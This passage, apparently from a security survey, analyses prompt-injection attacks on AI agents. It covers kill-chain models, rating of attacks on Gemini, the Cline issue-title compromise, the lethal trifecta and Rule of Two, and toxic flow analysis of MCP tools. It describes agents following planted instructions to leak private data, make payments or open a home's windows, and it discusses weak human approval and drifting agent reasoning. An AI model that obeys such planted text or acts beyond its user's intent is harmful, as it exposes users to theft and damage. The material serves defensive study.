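- Semantic infection: planted text enters the context while the agent observes.
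- Cognitive compromise: the text changes the agent's goals or plan as it orients itself and decides.
- Agency propagation: the agent acts by passing the harmful request on to other agents.
- Systemic execution: the attack has its effect on the outside world.

In the second phase, a function f represents how the agent turns its state, goals and memory into a plan. The attacker tries to change f so that the plan serves the attacker but still looks legitimate to filters and human reviewers.

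Piccardo and colleagues give the example of a travel assistant made up of several agents. A personal agent reads a conference email with instructions hidden in labels meant for screen readers, and decides that using a certain wallet would save money. It has no access to banking, so it sends three harmless-looking requests through a logistics agent to a financial agent, which combines them and makes an irreversible cryptocurrency payment. They present this as a validation of their framework, but they constructed the scenario themselves, so it is only an illustration.

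The Agentic Kill Chain would help less than the other chain with an attack that returns week after week, because it has no separate stage for remote control and treats memory as one of several ways to corrupt planning. It gives more detail about what happens between reading and acting, but its third phase fits only systems with several agents. If a single agent reads an email and deletes a file, the attack goes straight from the second phase to the fourth.

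Other researchers also treat the moment when text changes the agent's plan as a separate stage. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) takes five of its six stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and adds "context manipulation" because the catalogue has no equivalent. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for software that checks agents' actions, has four stages: injection, hijacking, execution and impact. It places the check between hijacking and execution because the software can inspect the tool call but can't observe the hijacking.

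### Rating attacks on Google's assistants

To decide which attacks to deal with first, a team needs more than a list of stages. Nassi and colleagues rated 14 scenarios against Google's Gemini assistants, using a method adapted from a cybersecurity standard for cars. In these scenarios, the attacker only had to send an email or invitation, or share a document.

In one demonstration, the user asked about upcoming events, and the title of a planted calendar invitation entered the assistant's context. When the user next thanked the assistant, it opened the windows of the user's home. Google had designed the system so that the calendar agent could not start the smart-home agent. But the calendar agent's output went to a central model that could start either, and the planted text reached the smart-home agent through that model.

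The assessor grades each scenario's financial, operational, safety and privacy damage separately, from negligible to critical, and uses the worst grade as the scenario's impact. For example, a loss under $100 is minor and one over $10,000 is critical. Leaking a user's meetings is severe, while leaking emails or live video is critical.

Likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, where a higher score means an easier attack. Nearly all the scenarios had the same scores:

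- 3 for equipment, because a laptop is enough
- 2 for expertise, about that of a computing graduate
- 3 for opportunity, because the attack works at any time
- 2 for knowledge, because the attacker needs the victim's email address
- 3 for preparation, which takes less than a day
- 2 for user interaction, because the victim only has to do something common, such as ask about meetings

The average is 15/6, or 2.5, and anything from 2.4 up counts as "very likely". Phishing scored 0 for interaction because the victim also has to type in personal details, and that score lowered its average to about 2.2, or "likely".

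A matrix then combines impact and likelihood into a risk rating. Four scenarios were rated critical: streaming video of the user, opening the windows, stealing emails and a worm that spreads by email. Two more were rated very high and four high. The paper says 73% were rated high or above, but its own list has 10 out of 14, or 71%. "Very likely" means that an attack is easy to carry out, not that it happens often. The researchers attacked only their own accounts, and they say attackers could build the worm from the email theft.

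Nassi and colleagues reported the problems to Google in February 2025. Before they published, Google extended its requests for user confirmation to more sensitive operations, improved its handling of suspicious links and deployed classifiers to detect planted instructions. Google says that it then reran the original attacks with many variations and that the defences held.

The paper also estimates that its proposed defences would reduce the risks to between very low and medium. With those defences, the six scores average 7/6, or about 1.17, just below the 1.2 at which an attack becomes "moderately likely". One more point on any factor would return all six medium risks to high. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the authors' judgement of how much harder the defences would make an attack.

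### An issue title and a stolen publishing token

In one of the best-documented real attacks, most of the chain was ordinary software. On 21 December 2025, the developers of Cline, an open-source AI coding tool, added a bot to sort issues on its GitHub repository. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the bot used Claude, could run shell commands and responded to any GitHub user. Each issue's title went directly into the model's prompt. The bot's GitHub permissions only let it read the repository and write to issues.

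However, the bot shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the job that published Cline's nightly releases. On GitHub, a job can access this cache even if its configuration doesn't mention caching. Anyone who could run commands through the bot could therefore tamper with files that the release job would later load, and that job had access to the credentials for publishing Cline.

Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, describes finding this flaw, reporting it on 1 January and trying several more times to reach the company. Khan published the details on 9 February, and Cline removed the bot within 30 minutes. By then someone else had apparently used it. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, recovered a deleted issue from public archives and reconstructed the attack:

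1. On 28 January an unknown account opened an issue whose title contained instructions for the bot. The wording came from a test repository that Khan had left public.
2. The bot followed the instructions and installed software from the attacker's copy of the repository.
3. That software planted altered files in the shared cache.
4. The nightly release job loaded the files, which exposed its publishing credentials.
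5. On 17 February someone used a stolen token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool on npm, a public registry of software packages.

The last step was possible because Cline deleted the wrong npm token when it replaced its credentials on 9 February, and the management page it checked did not show the one that was still active. On 10 February an anonymous person told Khan that they had working credentials. Khan passed this on, and the next day Cline replied that it had revoked them all.

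The unauthorised version stayed up for about eight hours and installed OpenClaw on users' machines. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites an estimate of about 4,000 downloads. Cline stresses that OpenClaw is legitimate software and that nobody accessed users' data. Bargury considers the incident extremely severe. The actual harm was small, but whoever held that token could have sent those users almost any software.

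Khan called the bot the attacker's most obvious way in but could not confirm it, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* (2026) says only that the actor "reportedly" exploited the bot. The recovered issue makes this route much more probable, but the attacker's scripts are gone, so the link between the issue and the stolen token is still an inference.

Separate reviews of the bot and the release job could easily have missed the shared cache that connected them. Cline has since stopped using caches in jobs that handle publishing credentials and replaced its long-lived npm tokens. Either denying the bot shell access or keeping the cache out of the release job would have stopped the attack before the theft.

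The agent played no part after the second step. Brodt and colleagues note that once an attacker can run code, a separate, conventional kill chain may begin. An analyst who examined only the prompt injection would have missed the later theft of the credentials.

### Skipped and repeated stages

A fixed sequence of stages does not neatly fit software that runs in a loop. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) divides an agent's work into eight stages, but notes that simple agents skip planning and reflection, while others may act and observe many times within one plan. Attacks vary too. Brodt and colleagues treat both reconnaissance and command and control as optional. Much of the fixed order in their chain comes from a few dependencies, such as command and control needing persistence.

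Memory attacks go through some of the stages twice. In the first session, the agent reads planted text and the only result is a saved note, which becomes the entry point in a later session. Truong-Le and colleagues place persistence after the agent's action, while Brodt and colleagues place it before. A memory attack can fit both descriptions because saving the note is an action. A worm also restarts the chain, because the message that one victim's assistant sends provides initial access to the next victim.

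AARM includes a case with no attacker, in which an agent's reasoning gradually drifts from what the user wanted. An analyst who always began with planted text would miss this case, even though it might end in the same harmful tool call as an attack.

Because some stages are optional, defenders can't assume that blocking any one stage will stop an attack. Blocking command and control would have affected only two of the 36 promptware incidents. All 36 needed planted text to get in and a harmful action that the agent was able to take. Nobody can yet keep planted text out reliably, so preventing harm depends heavily on which actions the agent can still take once the text is in its context.

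## Rules that limit which capabilities may be combined

The simplest way to screen for dangerous combinations is to describe each agent by a few yes-or-no properties and forbid certain sets of them. With three properties, for example, a rule that forbids only agents with all three allows the other seven combinations. A developer can apply such a rule in minutes, without knowing each tool's exact inputs and outputs or what an attacker might write.

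### The lethal trifecta

The best-known forbidden combination of capabilities is the "lethal trifecta", which Willison described in June 2025. An agent has all three parts if it can access private data, takes in untrusted content and can communicate externally in a way that could send data to an attacker.

Data theft through planted text requires an agent to have untrusted content, private data and external communication. Without untrusted content, the attacker has no way to give the agent instructions. Without private data, the agent has nothing worth stealing. Without external communication, the agent can read the private data but can't send it anywhere. This holds even if the model follows every planted instruction.

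External communication is probably the easiest of the three to overlook. Willison includes any tool that can make a web request, even to load an image, and links that the user might click. The EchoLeak attack on Copilot, for example, used the victim's browser instead of a messaging tool. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found this kind of flaw since 2023. The vendors fixed almost all of these flaws promptly, usually by closing the route through which data could leave. Vendors can't do that for users who combine tools from different sources themselves.

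A single tool can supply more than one property. An inbox, for example, contains private data, and anyone who knows the address can write to it. GitHub's MCP server supplied all three properties. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) counted 121 MCP servers with a tool that takes in outside content, 149 with one that reaches private data and 89 with one that accesses the network, but only two had all three kinds of tool. Reviewing servers one at a time would therefore rarely reveal the trifecta, although a user could create it by connecting two or three servers.

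### The Agents Rule of Two

The trifecta covers only data theft, and planted text can also make an agent delete files or transfer money. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a post from 31 October of that year, widens the model to include such actions. It defines three properties:

- A: the agent "can process untrustworthy inputs".
- B: it "can have access to sensitive systems or private data". Source code, company secrets and production settings all count.
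- C: it "can change state or communicate externally". Overwriting a file is a change of state.

An agent may have no more than two of these three properties within a session "until robustness research allows us to reliably detect and refuse prompt injection". A new session starts with a fresh context. If a task needs all three in one session, the agent should not operate autonomously and needs, at a minimum, supervision through human approval or "another reliable means of validation".

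Meta took the idea partly from the trifecta and partly from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Chromium's *The Rule Of 2* allows code to have at most two of three properties: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, dates the rule to 2019. Unsafe languages such as C++ permit memory errors that attackers can exploit, so a Chromium developer can often comply by switching to a safer language without changing the feature's inputs or privileges. Agent developers don't have that option because no language model yet reliably ignores planted instructions, so they have to restrict what the agent reads, what it can access or what it can do.

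Meta's main example is a hypothetical Email-Bot that summarises new mail, searches the inbox and sends replies. It has all three properties, so instructions hidden in a spam email could make it forward the user's private messages. Meta describes three permitted configurations:

| Configuration | Restriction | Why the attack fails |
|---|---|---|
| BC | The bot processes mail only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends | The planted text never enters the context |
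| AC | The bot has no sensitive data or systems, for instance because it runs in a test environment | There is nothing important to steal or damage |
| AB | The bot sends mail only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | The private messages can't reach the attacker |

AB is the most practical of these configurations and the closest to what vendors did when they fixed the flaws on Willison's list. In the AC configuration, Email-Bot has no real mailbox, so it is of little use as an email assistant. The BC configuration relies on the sender's identity, but the Morris II worm spread in messages from its victims' own assistants, so a friend's address doesn't prove that a friend wrote the text. A commentary on the security weblog mbgsec, also titled *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), questions how a developer could separate spam from private mail.

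Meta gives three more hypothetical examples. In one, a travel assistant searches the web and knows the user's personal details, so Meta restricts C. A person must confirm every booking or payment, and the assistant may open only web addresses that came from trusted sources. It may not construct addresses itself, because it could put private data in them.

A research assistant fills in forms and visits arbitrary websites, so it runs in a sandboxed browser without the user's logged-in sessions and receives little private information beyond the initial prompt. OpenAI's Atlas browser launched with a similar "logged out mode". Willison (2025) praises this mode as a tested pattern in *New prompt injection papers* and in an earlier post in the same series.

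The third example is a coding agent that works on a company's production systems. It needs B and C, so Meta filters everything it reads by author and lets people review content that the filter has wrongly blocked. The mbgsec commentary argues that this is unlikely to work because programmers don't sign most of their code changes. More recent advice for unattended coding agents, which Willison (2026) endorses, restricts B and C instead by running the agent in a sandbox, limiting its outgoing network traffic and keeping passwords and keys out of its reach.

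### Sessions and one-way switches

Because the limit applies to a session, an agent can have different pairs of properties in different sessions, and can sometimes change pairs within one. In Meta's example, an agent starts by browsing the internet in the AC configuration. Before it accesses internal systems, it loses the ability to communicate, which leaves it with AB. Text from the web remains in its context and may influence it, but the agent cannot send out anything it reads in the internal systems.

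The switch has to be one-way because the private data also stays in the context. If the agent could communicate again, an instruction planted during the browsing could make it send out what it had read since. The threat model therefore has to include the order of events, which a data-flow diagram leaves out.

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, propose a version of such a rule that software could enforce. It labels each permission by whether it involves untrusted input, sensitive data, or a channel that communicates externally or changes state. An agent's record contains every label it has had since its session began, including those of permissions it has given up. The program that issues permissions refuses any request that would put all three labels in that record. The agent can't clear its record by asking for a new session, and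 any sub-agents inherit the record.

Applied literally, this rule would forbid Meta's one-way switch. Browsing gives the agent U and X, and X stays on its record after the channel closes, so the agent can never obtain S. Keeping U and S on the record makes sense because whatever the agent has read is still in its context. But a closed channel can't carry data out, so keeping X is stricter than necessary to prevent data theft. The advantage is simplicity, since the program only has to keep a list rather than work out which sequences are safe.

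Both versions work only if a new session keeps nothing from earlier ones. Parkinson and colleagues explicitly assume that the agent's memory and caches are cleared along with its context. But many agents keep notes between sessions, and any session that retrieves a note based on a stranger's web page has property A. Meta's definition also leaves unclear whether "change state" includes changes to the agent's own stored state, a question the mbgsec commentary raises.

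### The dispute over safe pairs

Meta's original diagram labelled every combination of two properties "safe". Willison liked the rule but soon objected that untrusted input and the power to change state can cause harm without any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers access to any sensitive system. An agent without B, such as one in a tight sandbox, can write and communicate freely, but not with systems that matter to its user's security. Meta changed the label to "lower risk" and explained that the rule was a minimum requirement and not sufficient for security.

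Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection, but the rule's result then depends heavily on how an analyst interprets B. In the attack on Google's Gemini that opened the windows of a user's home, the planted calendar invitation supplied A and control of the windows supplied C. An analyst who took B to mean only private data could conclude that the rule permitted an agent with just A and C. Under Ayzenberg's reading, the smart-home system is sensitive, so the agent has all three properties and needs supervision.

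The same is true of most destructive actions, because the power to change something important is itself access to a sensitive system. B and C are largely the same property for these actions, so the analyst only needs to ask whether untrusted content can influence an important change. This is close to the original objection from Willison, who acknowledged that an explicit exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

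The other pairs also have risks. An agent with A and B can pass false information from a planted document to its user, which Meta considers less serious. An agent with B and C can do damage by mistake, with no attacker involved. Meta says the rule doesn't cover mistakes or excessive privileges, and that developers should still give an agent only the permissions it needs.

### Limited and open access

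Treating a property as yes-or-no also hides differences of degree. An agent that can contact five approved websites and one that can contact any address both communicate externally, unless the analyst decides that five is few enough not to count. Meta made this kind of decision when it called its travel assistant an AB agent because of the restrictions on C, even though the assistant still makes bookings and payments. Another analyst might reasonably disagree, especially if one of the approved websites let strangers read what the agent posted there.

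One alternative is to grade each capability. Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction*, which explains a security company's method for rating agents, scores network access from 0 to 4. An agent with no network access gets 0, one that can reach only an approved list gets 1, and one with completely open access gets 4. The company also keeps a yes-or-no rule, because low scores on other factors could otherwise hide a dangerous combination. An agent that has untrusted input, private data and any default channel to the outside scores at least 4.8 out of 10 for "attack surface", even if its weighted average is lower.

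Parkinson and colleagues would instead make permissions more expensive as the agent gets closer to a forbidden set. They multiply the cost by

s = 1 / (1 − φ)

where φ is the fraction of the forbidden set that the session already has. With one of the three properties, φ is 1/3 and the multiplier is 1.5. With two, it is 3. With all three it would be infinite, so the software simply refuses the request. The agent can see these costs and choose a cheaper way of doing its task. This is still only a proposal, and the properties themselves remain yes-or-no, so someone must still decide whether access to five websites counts as X.

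### Agents that need all three

Most commercial agents appear to have all three properties. *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, 2026) assessed 100 agents for Adversa AI and found the trifecta in 98% of them, all except one general assistant and one data-engineering agent. The sample consisted of prominent products from ten categories, so the figure doesn't describe all agents in use. The paper also defines the third property inconsistently, as outbound action in one place and the ability to execute tools in another. A tool that only does calculations on the user's machine would meet the second definition even though it can't send anything out.

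Neelou and colleagues' data doesn't establish their conclusion that one hostile document is enough to compromise almost any of these agents, because an agent can have all three properties and still resist most attacks. They also note that most demonstrations of complete injection attacks come from laboratories. But the figure suggests that few products comply with the Rule of Two simply by lacking a property. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a survey from 2026, likewise finds all three in OpenClaw.

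Property C may also be getting harder to avoid. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites an analysis by Stein of 177,436 published MCP tools. Tools that directly modify something outside the agent rose from 27% to 65% of tool use between November 2024 and February 2026.

For an agent with all three properties, the Rule of Two relies on supervision, usually human approval. Meta acknowledges that users may confirm a warning without thinking. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may well have been harmless, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness, but people who approve nearly every request are likely to miss the rare harmful one.

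Even a careful approver may lack the information they need. Neelou and colleagues point out that an agent running a business process often selects the evidence the approver sees. Supervision may also fail to start. Atlas has a "watch mode" that should pause the agent on sensitive websites when the user looks away, but Willison tried GitHub and a banking site, and neither seemed to trigger it.

Adversa AI accounts for some of these problems when it scores an agent's controls on actions from 0 to 3. An agent scores at most 1 if its user can bypass approval in a single step or permanently exempt a type of command. Meta also expects human approval to be impractical for some background tasks and is studying whether other AI agents could do the checking. Such a checker would have to withstand attackers who adapt to it, which published defences have mostly failed to do.

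### When a team breaks the rule

The Rule of Two can also miss a problem when several agents share the work. In *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, Alhindi (2026) built a five-agent team that pays a company's suppliers. The team runs on seL4, a small operating-system kernel that strictly controls which tools each agent can call and which agents it can contact. One agent can only read suppliers' emails. The others check invoices, coordinate the work, approve payments and make them. Each agent has at most two of the three properties, so each complies with the rule on its own.

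Alhindi then checked the team as a whole. R(U) is the set of agents that untrusted text can reach, either directly or through other agents, and R(P) is the set that private data can reach in the same way. The team breaks the rule if any agent is in both sets and can change state or send something out. Four of the five agents met this condition, because the email agent passes text to the invoice agent, and the text can spread from there to the rest.

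To test this prediction, Alhindi planted a request to change a supplier's bank details in an email from that supplier. In 40 runs, the request reached the coordinator 23 times, and the coordinator changed the details seven times. The team had approved the invoices before the change, so no money went to the attacker, but the next payment to that supplier would have gone to the wrong account.

Alhindi fixed the system by replacing the email agent with a simple program that contains no language model. It extracts the invoice number, order number, total and supplier from each email and discards everything else. In another 40 runs, the note reached no agent and no bank details changed. The experiment used one attack email and an older model, GPT-4o mini, so the rates are weak evidence about other systems.

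The repair works because paying an invoice requires only a few fixed fields. If the team had to summarise customers' messages, an agent would need to read the full text. For such cases, Alhindi suggests cutting links between agents so that the text reaches fewer of them, or ensuring that no agent the text reaches has both private data and the power to act.

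## Tracing flows between tools

Alhindi found the fault in the payment team by identifying the agents that both untrusted text and private data could reach. Toxic flow analysis applies much the same idea to the tools of a single agent. Invariant Labs (2025), the research division of the security company Snyk, published the method in July. A toxic flow is a sequence of tool calls that would end in a security violation, such as a leak, even though each tool works as intended. Analysts look for these sequences in advance by drawing a flow graph, in which an edge from one tool to another means that the first tool's output can influence the second's input.

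### Labels, paths and scores

Snyk Labs' *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025) divides the method into two steps, building the graph and then finding and scoring the dangerous paths. Snyk's *Understanding Toxic Flows in MCP and the Hidden Risk of AI-Native Systems* gives more detail, and in practice the analyst does four things:

1. List every tool the agent can call, the servers that offer them and the outside systems they reach.
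2. Label each tool by how far its output deserves trust, how sensitive its data is and whether it can send data out.
3. Draw the sequences in which the agent could use the tools, and mark the steps that cross a trust boundary.
4. Search for paths that lead from untrusted input through sensitive data to an outlet, and score them.

Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference*, part of the documentation for the company's scanner, defines the labels. An untrusted content tool is one whose output could be malicious, such as a tool that fetches web pages. A private data tool exposes private data to the agent, for example by reading a file on the user's machine. A public sink tool can get information to the attacker, for example by sending a message to any phone number or writing to a public repository that the attacker can read. An agent with all three kinds of tool has a data-leak flow, which is the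 lethal trifecta with a specific tool named for each part.

A fourth label, destructive, applies to tools that take irreversible actions, such as deleting a file or sending money. An untrusted content tool and a destructive tool are enough to create a destructive flow, even without private data.

The scores should help a team decide which flows to fix first. Snyk suggests considering how sensitive the data is, how easy the attack would be, how much the agent can access and where the data would go. A path that could send production passwords to any web address matters more than one that could send harmless metadata to an internal system. But Snyk gives no weights or formula, so two teams could rank the same flows differently.

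### Counting combinations

An agent may combine its tools in ways nobody planned, so Invariant Labs argues that analysts must consider every possible subset of the tools, known as the power set. A set of n tools has 2ⁿ subsets, so ten tools have 1,024 and twenty have more than a million.

The number is larger still when order matters. An agent that calls each of ten tools at most once has 9,864,101 possible sequences, counting the one with no calls. Real agents can call the same tool repeatedly, so the number of possible sequences has no upper limit.

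Ten is also a small number of tools. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Snyk collected data from nearly 9,700 developer environments, and that the busiest was running more than 80 MCP servers at once. At nine tools per server, the average in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, that environment would have over 700 tools, and the number of subsets would have more than 200 digits.

Nobody could test all these combinations, but analysing them takes far less work because the analyst can label each tool instead. Ten tools and three labels require only 30 yes-or-no decisions. Suppose three of the tools return untrusted content, four others read private data and another two can send data out. There are then 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 ways to choose one tool of each kind. Any larger set that contains one of these combinations is dangerous for the same reason, so the analyst doesn't need to list it separately. If no tool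 can send data out, there are no data-leak flows.

It is less clear how much the graph adds, because a single agent's shared context connects nearly every tool to every other. Private data can even enter the context before the planted text does, and the attacker then needs only a tool that can send it out. Searching such a graph gives the same yes-or-no answer as checking for the trifecta, although it also identifies the tools responsible. The scanner's definition of a data-leak flow lists only the three kinds of tool, without specifying any connections between them. The edges matter more when connections are restricted, as in a team where some agents cannot contact each other.

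Snyk advises repeating the analysis whenever the tools change. An agent that reads tickets and private files may have no way to send data out until someone adds a general tool for web requests. After that, a malicious instruction in any ticket could make the agent send out any file it can read.

### The GitHub MCP exploit

GitHub's official MCP server lets an agent work with the repositories its user can access, including private ones. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), published two months before the full method, showed how a stranger could use this to obtain private data. The company says its automated analyser found the path. For the demonstration, it set up a user with a public repository, which held a simple Pac-Man game, and several private repositories. The attack had four steps:

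1. The attacker opens an issue on the public repository and includes instructions for an agent.
2. The user asks the agent to look at the open issues, and the agent reads the planted one. This is the untrusted content.
3. The agent follows the instructions and reads the private repositories. This is the private data.
4. The agent puts what it found into a pull request (a proposed change to the code) on the public repository. Anyone can read it there, so this is the public sink.

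The demonstration used Claude Opus 4 in Claude Desktop. The agent revealed the names of private projects, the invented user's salary and a plan to move to South America. Claude Desktop asks users to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many people choose to always allow calls and stop watching them.

All the tools in this path came from GitHub and worked correctly, so a reviewer could have read all of the server's code without finding a mistake. Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not solve the problem by patching the server.

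The case also shows that a label on a tool can be too coarse. A pull request publishes data if the repository is public, but not if it is private. Invariant Labs' suggested fix therefore depends on the details of each call. A program outside the model blocks any call that involves a second repository in the same session, so an agent that has read the public issues can't then open a private repository. This rule also blocks legitimate work that involves two repositories, such as copying a correction from one to the other.

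GitHub (2025) later took a narrower measure. In August 2025 it announced that its remote MCP server would scan tool calls involving public repositories for exposed secrets, such as access tokens, and block them by default. It acknowledged that this would not stop leaks of other data. The scan would probably not have stopped Invariant Labs' demonstration, because the demonstration leaked a salary, which the scan does not look for.

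Another case from the summer of 2025 involved several products. Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent, and developers can connect it to Jira, which companies use to track tasks. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* points out that many companies automatically copy customers' support requests into Jira, so an outsider can create a ticket by sending an email. In Zenity Labs' test, Cursor was running in a mode that doesn't ask for approval, and a planted ticket led it to find a login token in the user's code and send it out. The agent had refused an earlier, more direct attempt. Cursor's developers replied that this was a known issue and advised users to connect only servers that access trusted content.

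Snyk Labs' *What is the “Cursor + Jira MCP 0-Click” vulnerability?* (2025) acknowledges that the company's own scanner would have missed this path because it checked only servers that users had installed, while the attack also relied on tools that came with Cursor. Snyk Labs then added an option to include built-in tools. An analyst working by hand could easily make the same mistake, because people tend to list what they have connected and forget what the agent could already do.

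### A census of MCP tools

*Parasites in the Toolchain* measured how common the parts of such paths are among public MCP servers. In its threat model, the attacker can place text where one of the victim's tools will retrieve it, and has an email inbox or web server that can receive stolen data. The attacker can't break into the victim's application, model or MCP servers, can't intercept the traffic between them and doesn't need to know which files or tools the victim has. Much of the earlier research on MCP assumed that the victim had installed a malicious server, which is harder for an attacker to arrange.

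An attack has three phases. During ingestion, the agent reads the planted text while doing an ordinary task. During collection, the text leads the agent to read private data. During disclosure, the agent sends that data to the attacker. Each phase needs a tool that can carry it out, and the three capabilities closely match Invariant Labs' labels for untrusted content, private data and public sinks.

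The paper attributes the problem to two causes in the design of MCP. First, nothing stops the content a tool retrieves from influencing which tools the agent calls next. Second, MCP doesn't enforce least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the access its task requires. An agent looking up forum posts can therefore read any file its file tool can reach.

For the census, the researchers collected 1,360 servers from two public directories and an open-source list. They included only servers they could run directly from a package. Together these servers offered 12,230 tools, which the researchers classified in two stages.

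In the first stage, a language model used the description and input format of every tool to classify which of the three capabilities it had. The model processed all of a server's tools together. Three people then checked the classifications and settled disagreements by majority vote. This stage identified 5,666 tools, or 46%, as potentially risky.

In the second stage, the researchers ran the tools in Cursor, using prompts that named the tool to call. Where they could, they supplied fake sensitive data and watched for tools that read it or sent it on. A language model examined the logs, and three people again checked its conclusions. This stage confirmed 1,062 tools (8.7% of the total) on 370 servers (27.2%).

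Of the confirmed tools, 487 could take in outside text, 406 could read private data and 190 could send data out. Only 19 could do more than one of these things, so an attacker would nearly always need to combine several tools. The servers also tended to specialise:

| Phase | Category with the most such servers | Category with the highest share of such servers |
|---|---|---|
| Ingestion | Information retrieval (36 servers) | Social media (28%) |
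| Collection | Development and testing (32 servers) | Development and testing (29%) |
| Disclosure | Communication and email (20 servers) | Communication and email (37%) |

These results mostly follow from what the servers are for. Search and social media servers retrieve what other people have written, development servers read settings and logs that may contain passwords, and email servers send messages.

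A server counts as exploitable, and so is part of the 27.2%, if it has at least one tool that is useful in one phase. That could include a server that only searches the web and can't leak anything by itself. The 370 servers were not all obscure projects, since 82 had at least 100 stars on GitHub, which users give to projects they like or want to follow.

The figures could also be too low. About 30% of servers required accounts that the researchers had trouble obtaining, and others were hard to set up or ran unreliably. Some of the 4,604 tools that the second stage did not confirm may therefore have the capability their descriptions suggest. The paper doesn't separate the tools that failed the test from those that couldn't be tested, so the true share is probably between 8.7% and 46%.

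### Wrong labels and unlikely paths

Toxic flow analysis depends on accurate labels. Snyk Labs uses AI classifiers to assign them, and the census suggests how accurate this might be. In its first stage, 85.5% of the capabilities that the model assigned were correct, and the model found 98% of those that the reviewers considered present. Wrong labels are less of a problem for a scanner than missing ones, because someone can dismiss a false warning, but a missing label hides a path completely. However, the reviewers saw the model's summary and reasoning when they decided, so they may have agreed with it too readily.

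Human checking did not remove every inconsistency either. The paper's table of the riskiest servers lists a server for Hacker News, a public discussion site, as having nine tools that can send data out and no ingestion tools, which take in outside text. The accompanying discussion cites the same server as an example of one with many ingestion tools. An analyst who relied on the table would miss an obvious entry point for untrusted content.

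Some labels depend on facts that aren't in any tool's description. A Jira tool has the same description whether a company lets only employees write tickets or imports customers' emails, but outsiders can write to the agent only in the second case. The person who runs the system needs to supply this information.

A general command tool causes a different problem, because it can have every label at once. The census found two tools with all three capabilities. One of them, execute-command, can download a web page, read a local file or upload data, depending on the command. Many coding agents have a similar tool. A scanner would be right to report a toxic flow for each such tool, but the owner could remove every other tool and still get the same warning. The risk depends mainly on the guards around the tool, such as a sandbox with no network access, and the tool's description may not mention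 them.

The analysis also finds possible flows, including many that are unlikely. To test whether complete paths worked, the census researchers built ten chains from popular tools and ran each ten times in Cursor, with approvals turned off. For nine of the chains, they had paired tools from different servers at random. Nine of the ten chains leaked data at least once, but only 36 of the 100 runs succeeded. The chain that never worked combined a web scraper, a work-planning board and a tool that creates folders in a music collection. The researchers attribute this to the tools having so little to do with each other that the model had no natural reason to use them together.

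The choice of model made even more difference. The researchers tested one common combination of tools, which fetched web pages, read files and sent email, with several models and applications. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each resisted all 75 attempts, while DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked data in most of theirs. The flow graph, which is the same for all four models, shows what could happen if a model obeyed the planted text. A team needs other evidence to estimate how often a model would obey it. The 75 attempts used only three styles of prompt, so resisting all of them doesn't make the path safe.

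### From MCP-scan to Agent Scan

Invariant Labs released toxic flow analysis as an early preview in MCP-scan, a free command-line tool that examines the agents on a user's machine. Snyk has since renamed the tool Agent Scan and extended it. Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference* originally covered only MCP servers, but a later version also includes warnings for skills that fetch untrusted public content, mishandle passwords or make payments. Snyk says the tool has supported skills since version 0.4.

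Using the scanner also carries risks. It has to start a local server to read its tool descriptions, which means running commands that somebody else may have written. It now asks for consent before starting each server, and Snyk recommends scanning untrusted servers inside a sandbox. Users also need a Snyk account, and the scanner sends Snyk their skills and the names and descriptions of their tools. Snyk says it does not store or log the contents or results of tool calls.

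Gearscope's *Snyk Agent Scan* (May 2026), a small independent review, found that version 0.5.4 had six codes for toxic flows, up from two. That version also had a command for installing a guard that checks an agent's tool calls before they run, so a team could block a dangerous sequence as well as find it. Gearscope had no Snyk account, so it could not test how well the scanner detects problems.

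Snyk's version for companies, described in *Agent Supply Chain Security*, gives each MCP server separate scores from 0 to 1,000 for exposure to untrusted content, access to private data and destructive capabilities, among other risks. By default, a score of 600 or more raises an issue. The software scores local servers from a catalogue without starting them, which avoids the danger of running unknown commands, but a server that isn't in the catalogue gets no score. The documentation lists no score for the ability to send data out and none for combinations of servers. A team that relied on these scores alone would be reviewing components one at a time, and two servers that each scored 500 would raise no issue even if they completed a path together.

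The consultancy Thoughtworks has assessed the technique twice in its Technology Radar, a regular review of new methods and tools. The first assessment, *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (November 2025), put it in the "Assess" category, for things worth exploring, and called it one of several promising approaches still at an early stage. In April 2026 Thoughtworks kept it in that category but described it much more favourably, as a primary technique for examining agents. The consultancy strongly encouraged teams to use the analysis, along with tools such as Agent Scan, and reported that its own teams had seen similar risks in skills. Neither assessment includes measurements of how many toxic flows the technique finds or misses, so the stronger recommendation mainly reflects the consultancy's experience and its concern about agents like OpenClaw that ask for broad permissions.

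## Finding dangerous chains in agent code and skills

Toxic flow analysis labels each tool as a whole, largely from its description. Source code gives more detail because it shows what a tool does with its inputs. ChainFuzzer, AgentSecGraph and KnotScryer, three systems from 2026, automatically search code or skill files for routes from untrusted text to a harmful operation.

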